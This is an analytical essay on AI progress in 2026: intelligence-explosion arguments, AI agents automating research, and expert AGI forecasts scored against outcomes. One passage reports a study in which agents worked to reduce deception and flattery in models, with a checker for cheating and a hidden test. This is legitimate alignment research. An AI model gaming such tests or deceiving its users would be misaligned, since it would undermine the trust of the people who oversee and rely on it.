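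Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) argues that forecasts should rely mainly on concepts already tested on real problems, especially those from the economics of growth. Dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but Hanson counted only three occasions when the growth rate rose suddenly and sharply and stayed high. AIs' ability to redesign themselves would be one more factor, and most factors do not cause such a jump. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives another of his reasons to doubt such a jump, which is that most innovation consists of many small improvements.

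Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about computer chips. Human engineers, whose brains do not get any faster, had doubled computing speed about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on the chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on. The total approaches 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite. He thought the thought experiment showed that progress should accelerate once researchers benefited from their own results, though he did not believe the exact figure.

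The total time stays finite only because each round takes half as long as the one before. If making a new generation of chips always took at least six months, speed would double at most once every six months and never become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time, and argues that earlier work neglected it. It finds that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

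So far, progress has been closer to what Hanson expected, with several companies advancing together for years and no single system leaving the others far behind. He was less accurate about the technology, because he expected the first powerful machines to be digital copies of human brains. The debate was also about machines that can carry out the whole cycle of research themselves, and nobody has shown that such a system exists.

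### AI research by AI

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding takes up 40% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes only 1.7 times as fast.

Researchers at Anthropic have also given AI agents entire research problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. On their scale, a score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as one trained on the correct answers. According to Anthropic, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

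*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test, covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time and sharing their results.

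Each method's score combined three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With only two tests, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 90% on the other would score √(0.4 × 0.9) = 60%. A method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by focusing on an easy test. A separate program checked their code for cheating, and the researchers kept a further test hidden. The agents' top methods improved the results on the hidden test for all ten problems.

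Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The contest was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have benefited from luck. But the ability to make 150 attempts is a real advantage of machines, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. People had still chosen the problems and built tests that gave the agents a clear score within about an hour, conditions in which Sotala's experts also do best.

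AI has done much worse when there is no such score. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

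When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, they did no better. Two of them scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A company whose AI can test ideas with little computing may not need it to be good at judging them beforehand. Good judgement matters much more when a single experiment takes months of computing, or when nobody has a reliable way to measure success.

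### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were already speeding up its own development substantially, models should be improving faster than before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of ability, did start to rise faster in 2024. But Epoch AI attributed this to new training methods, and AI was doing much less of the research then than it does now.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, a five-point gain should take about four months. In November Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so the result was not limited to one company. But models come out at irregular intervals, so one early record is weak evidence of a new trend.

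AI could be contributing to progress even if the rate of progress is steady. In Bostrom's formula, the rate stays constant if effort and resistance rise in proportion, so AI's help might be making up for research becoming harder. Companies have also been spending more on computing, and a point on the index need not represent the same amount of useful ability at 170 as at 130. To detect an intelligence explosion, we would need to know whether progress was accelerating by more than the extra money and computing could explain, which the index alone cannot show.

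### Superhuman in some fields

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, but the abilities of 2026 systems are still very uneven. They outperform nearly everyone at many kinds of mathematics and programming. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup, but it did worse than chance at choosing between research proposals, so it is not a superintelligence by this definition.

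An AI system could start an intelligence explosion before becoming superintelligent because, as Benthall notes, it would need only the abilities involved in improving intelligence. It could be bad at negotiation and unable to cook and still greatly speed up AI research.

The unevenness of AI skills also affects how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. A machine counts as human-level only once its weakest important skills match people's, and by then most of its other skills may far exceed people's. The remaining step would be to raise those last few skills from matching people's to greatly exceeding them. This could be quick even without an intelligence explosion, or slow if the last skills are hard to practise, as judging research is.

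## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Few experts in 2016 shared Shakirov's view that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 10 years. Most researchers who answered polls expected it around the middle of the century or later. We can now check some of their forecasts. The polls defined human-level AI in different ways, and the definition matters more now that some academics say human-level AI has already arrived.

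### What researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known poll in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 100 most-cited AI scientists, 29 replied, and their median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

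Müller and Bostrom also polled people at several conferences and members of the Greek AI association. The median 50% date of all 170 respondents was 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited scientists' date. This was mainly because 72 of the respondents had attended AGI conferences, whose attendees tend to think AGI is feasible. The scientists' date of 2050 is therefore a better guide to the field, although it comes from only 29 people. Only 40% of all respondents listed neural networks among the approaches likely to contribute most, compared with 48% for cognitive science.

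Katja Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in their 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The researchers' averaged probabilities gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. A 50% chance of automating all jobs was 120 years away.

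Individual experts differed even more. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, thought human-level AI might be hundreds of years away. In 2016 he gave managers a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or in the near future.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had published a whole probability distribution at the end of 2011. It was a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with its peak (the mode) in 2025 and its mean in 2028. We can work out the median from these two figures. If T is the number of years after 2011, then for a log-normal curve

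mode = median × e^(−σ²) and mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. The mode is 14 and the mean is 17, so σ² = ⅔ × ln(17/14) = 0.13 and the median is about 15.9 years. Legg therefore thought AGI was as likely as not by about 2027, more than 20 years before the date that the most-cited scientists gave soon afterwards.

### What Etzioni's poll showed

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published a poll in MIT Technology Review to show that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had written in March to 193 of its fellows, who have long and distinguished careers in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied.

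| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked experts for a date, not whether they thought AI was dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" but was worried anyway, because a serious problem may take decades to solve. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

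Müller and Bostrom had asked directly about the danger, and more than half of the most-cited scientists who replied gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI's effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Their dates were also consistent with Etzioni's results. They typically expected HLMI around 2050 and gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, which suggests a date around 2080. People with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016.

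The categories also concealed how likely respondents thought an early arrival was. Someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 60% chance of a later date would probably have given the same answer as someone certain it would take a century. Dafoe and Russell overstated the results in the other direction when they suggested the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", since a person can think something likely without thinking it inevitable.

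Etzioni's poll was still good evidence that very few leading researchers expected superintelligence soon. None of the 80 respondents expected it within 10 years, and by March 2026 that forecast had proved correct.

### How the wording changed the dates

Grace's group randomly assigned researchers different versions of the same question, so we can see how much the wording mattered. These are the median answers.

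| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will HLMI have a 50% chance of existing? | 40 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 30% |
| In how many years will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | 90 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 10% |
| How likely is it that machines can do every occupation within 20 years? | 0.01% |

The first two answers conflict, because one is a 50% chance within 40 years and the other is a 30% chance over the same period. People consistently gave later forecasts when they were asked for the probability by a fixed date.

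The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the automation of all occupations conflict even more. Every occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI therefore cannot arrive before machines can do all jobs, yet researchers expected it 50 years earlier. One likely reason is that the people who gave dates for all jobs had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought machines would take over very late. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

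This gap persisted in Grace's 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the survey's 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The review says that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply, so adoption should make no difference. The 69-year gap comes mostly from how people think about the questions.

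Grace and colleagues also tried an indirect method that Hanson had suggested. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. If an area has covered 20% of the distance in 10 years, it needs another 40 years at the same rate. Hanson had found that this method gave much later dates than asking for a date directly.

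Many researchers in these surveys therefore seem to have worked out a date on the spot rather than reported one they already had in mind. They also did not realise how much they disagreed. More than half thought their view of HLMI differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, although those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

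### Scoring the forecasts of 2016

Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. The table uses the median answers from Grace's survey. The published paper instead averaged respondents' probabilities, and gave somewhat later dates for translation (2024), school essays (2026) and truck driving (2027).

| Task | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | On time: Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
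| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2021–22 | Late: robots in demonstrations were still slower in 2024 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | About on time, with models like GPT-4 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2023 | On time: GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays |
| Drive a truck for a living | 2026 | Undecided: driverless trucks began carrying freight on one Texas route in 2025 |
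| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | About five years early |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | About six years early, with DeepMind's Agent57 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | About 25 years early: a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, when the best student had 90 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Largely met in 2026, about 40 years early |

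If the forecasts are good, about half of the events should happen by their 50% dates, so one event happening a few years early or late does not by itself make a forecast wrong. Here seven out of nine happened by their dates, which suggests that the researchers were too cautious. But these nine were the easiest to judge of more than 30 tasks, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

The researchers' forecasts for language and games were either right or a few years too late. They were too optimistic about laundry, which requires physical manipulation, and their forecasts for mathematics were off by decades. AI has not quite completed the theorem task, because the task included choosing which theorems to prove, and the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed.

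Ng's rule was about right for the products of 2016, but it did not predict how quickly the limit would rise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. In May 2026 it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% chance of success at tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, or about 11,000 seconds. Software is one of the areas where AI performs best, so the figure would be lower for many other kinds of work.

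### Later forecasts of mathematics

Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were still far too cautious long after 2016. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered Grace's next survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In 2025, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

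Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and cites two reasons for the mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A model with a very low score can therefore be only a few doublings from a high one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

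Todd compared how several groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

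Some forecasters who don't run companies did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the volunteers in its previous survey were about right on test scores for 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue. The volunteers' median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

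This record is a limited reason to take early dates for AGI more seriously, because a person who always expects rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. AI's test scores also rose much faster than its effect on the economy, and most forecasters, Todd included, had correctly expected little change in overall employment or output so far. The company heads have made bad forecasts too. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

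### Forecasts in 2026

The newest large survey is the eighth round of LEAP, from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile employee on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

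The panel's experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The experts' unconditional 50% date is therefore around 2057.

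The next table compares the main surveys. The figures for 2019 come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

| Survey | Respondents | What the machine must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most-cited AI scientists | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
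| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Every or almost every task people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

Both the question and the respondents changed between 2023 and 2026, so the row for 2026 doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is much fairer, and the date moved 13 years closer in that one year. Forecasts on the website Metaculus moved further. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that its median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

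The LEAP panel's forecasts may still be too slow. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's longest task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result of 3.1 hours came out on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But software tasks are only one part of the panel's definition of AGI, and its last requirement covers the non-physical occupation where AI does worst, which could take much longer than the average one.

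People who build AI give earlier dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. On 25 November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do, rather than everything the most gifted people can do.

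Legg's new forecast is much more confident than his 2011 one. He now gives a 65% chance that AGI will arrive between late November 2026 and the start of 2028. His 2011 curve, adjusted for the years that have already passed without AGI, gives about 14% for the same period. Recent progress presumably explains most of the difference, though an easier definition of AGI may contribute.

The AI Futures Project, known for a 2025 scenario of very fast progress called *AI 2027*, has moved in the same direction. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of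 AI. The forecast depends on this very rough number, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Hassabis and Legg can see models that outsiders cannot, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. We can't tell from either fact whether their forecasts are right, but the dates they have set are soon enough for everybody to check.

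### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models already have human-level intelligence, so its arrival no longer needs forecasting. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) used a common definition of human-level intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

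Chen and colleagues mainly compared the models with individual people. They reasoned that general intelligence cannot require mastering every subject or avoiding all mistakes, because nobody does either. In the university's account of the article, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, and the next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues thought the models had reached the first two levels and did not need to reach the third, because few people do. Since the proofs of late 2026, the models have had a good claim to the third level in mathematics.

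Chen and colleagues also answered a list of objections, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote and discuss.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The models have no model of the world | They need only be able to say what would happen if things were different |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent |
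| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech |
| They make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently |
| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |

The reply about data is right if intelligence means what a system can do now, but it fails under Chollet's definition, which counts the player who took one year as more intelligent. The reply about world models is too weak, because a large enough list of stored answers could also include what would happen if things were different. The Othello experiments are much better evidence, because changing a network's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

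Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, noticed a tension in Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies. They define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but call it a human-centred bias to count physical tasks. They could fix this by leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as LEAP does. Their conclusion would then be about a narrower but still important kind of intelligence.

### Whether we may judge machines as we judge people

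Chen and colleagues argue that we call other people intelligent without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines by their behaviour too. Vannacci replied in *Nature* (*AI and the human mind*, 2026) that the two cases are not comparable. We do not fully understand how the human mind works, and we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. But we built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising next-word prediction. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without intelligence, and would accept a system as AGI only if it did something its known mechanism could not fully explain.

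No machine could pass that test, since everything a machine does has a mechanism. People might eventually fail it too, if neuroscientists work out exactly how the brain produces thought, but we would not then conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. We can also know that engineers trained a model to predict words without knowing how it predicts them. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful".

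The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we should also use everything else we know. In a grocery shop we can recognise fruit at a glance, but if we knew that many people were making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, good answers from a machine trained to produce human-sounding text are weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a person.

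The evidence still has some value. Someone who suspects that a fruit is imitation can cut it open or plant the seeds. With a language model, we can look for an internal representation or set a problem that nobody has solved. The models have passed several checks of both kinds, so Maudlin's objection is weaker in December than it was in February. It still applies in subjects where fluent answers are our only evidence.

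### LeCun's objection to "general"

Yann LeCun argues that text alone will not produce human-level AI. In December 2025 he also said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised.

LeCun supported this by counting possible tasks. Suppose a task consists of answering yes or no to a pattern of signals, each of which is on or off. Two signals can form four patterns, and each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. With n signals there are

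2^(2ⁿ)

LeCun argued that because the optic nerve has about a million fibres, the number of possible visual tasks is unimaginably large, and a brain can learn only a tiny fraction of them. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis was right about this argument, because it relies on tasks that have no pattern to learn, as does Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem. But LeCun's point does affect what "general" means, since researchers mostly compare AI with people on tasks that people happen to be good at or find useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that some people think general intelligence does not exist even in humans, but set this view aside as too far from most discussion of AI.

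### One set of systems, several verdicts

Much of the disagreement disappears when we apply each definition to the same systems. The verdicts below are for December 2026.

| Definition of human-level AI or AGI | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|
| Broad competence comparable to an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes |
| Most professions, as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom) | Unclear |
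| The cognitive tasks people can typically do (Legg's minimal AGI) | Not yet, according to Legg |
| The full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Not yet, according to Hassabis |
| 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, better than the 90th percentile (LEAP) | No sign that most of the panel thinks so |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people (Grace's group) | No |

Müller and Bostrom's definition is unclear because it doesn't explain "most professions", which they later admitted it should have done. The phrase could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, and many people do physical work. They also thought an HLMI could very probably pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince judges in conversation that it is human. According to Johnson, researchers found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That does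 not make GPT-4.5 an HLMI, because a machine can imitate a person in conversation without being able to do most people's jobs.

The definition used by Grace's group is too strict, because a single important failure is enough to rule a system out. AI's poor record at choosing between research proposals would count, as would any household task that a robot cannot do as cheaply as a cleaner. A system could transform most office work and still fall short of the definition for decades. Chen and colleagues' definition is too lenient, because it allows the gaps in ability that any individual has. A system can meet it and still be unable to replace an employee whose job depends on skills the system lacks.

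As a more definite test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be hard to dismiss as repetition of the training data. But almost no human physicist could have passed, so failure would not show that a system was below human level.
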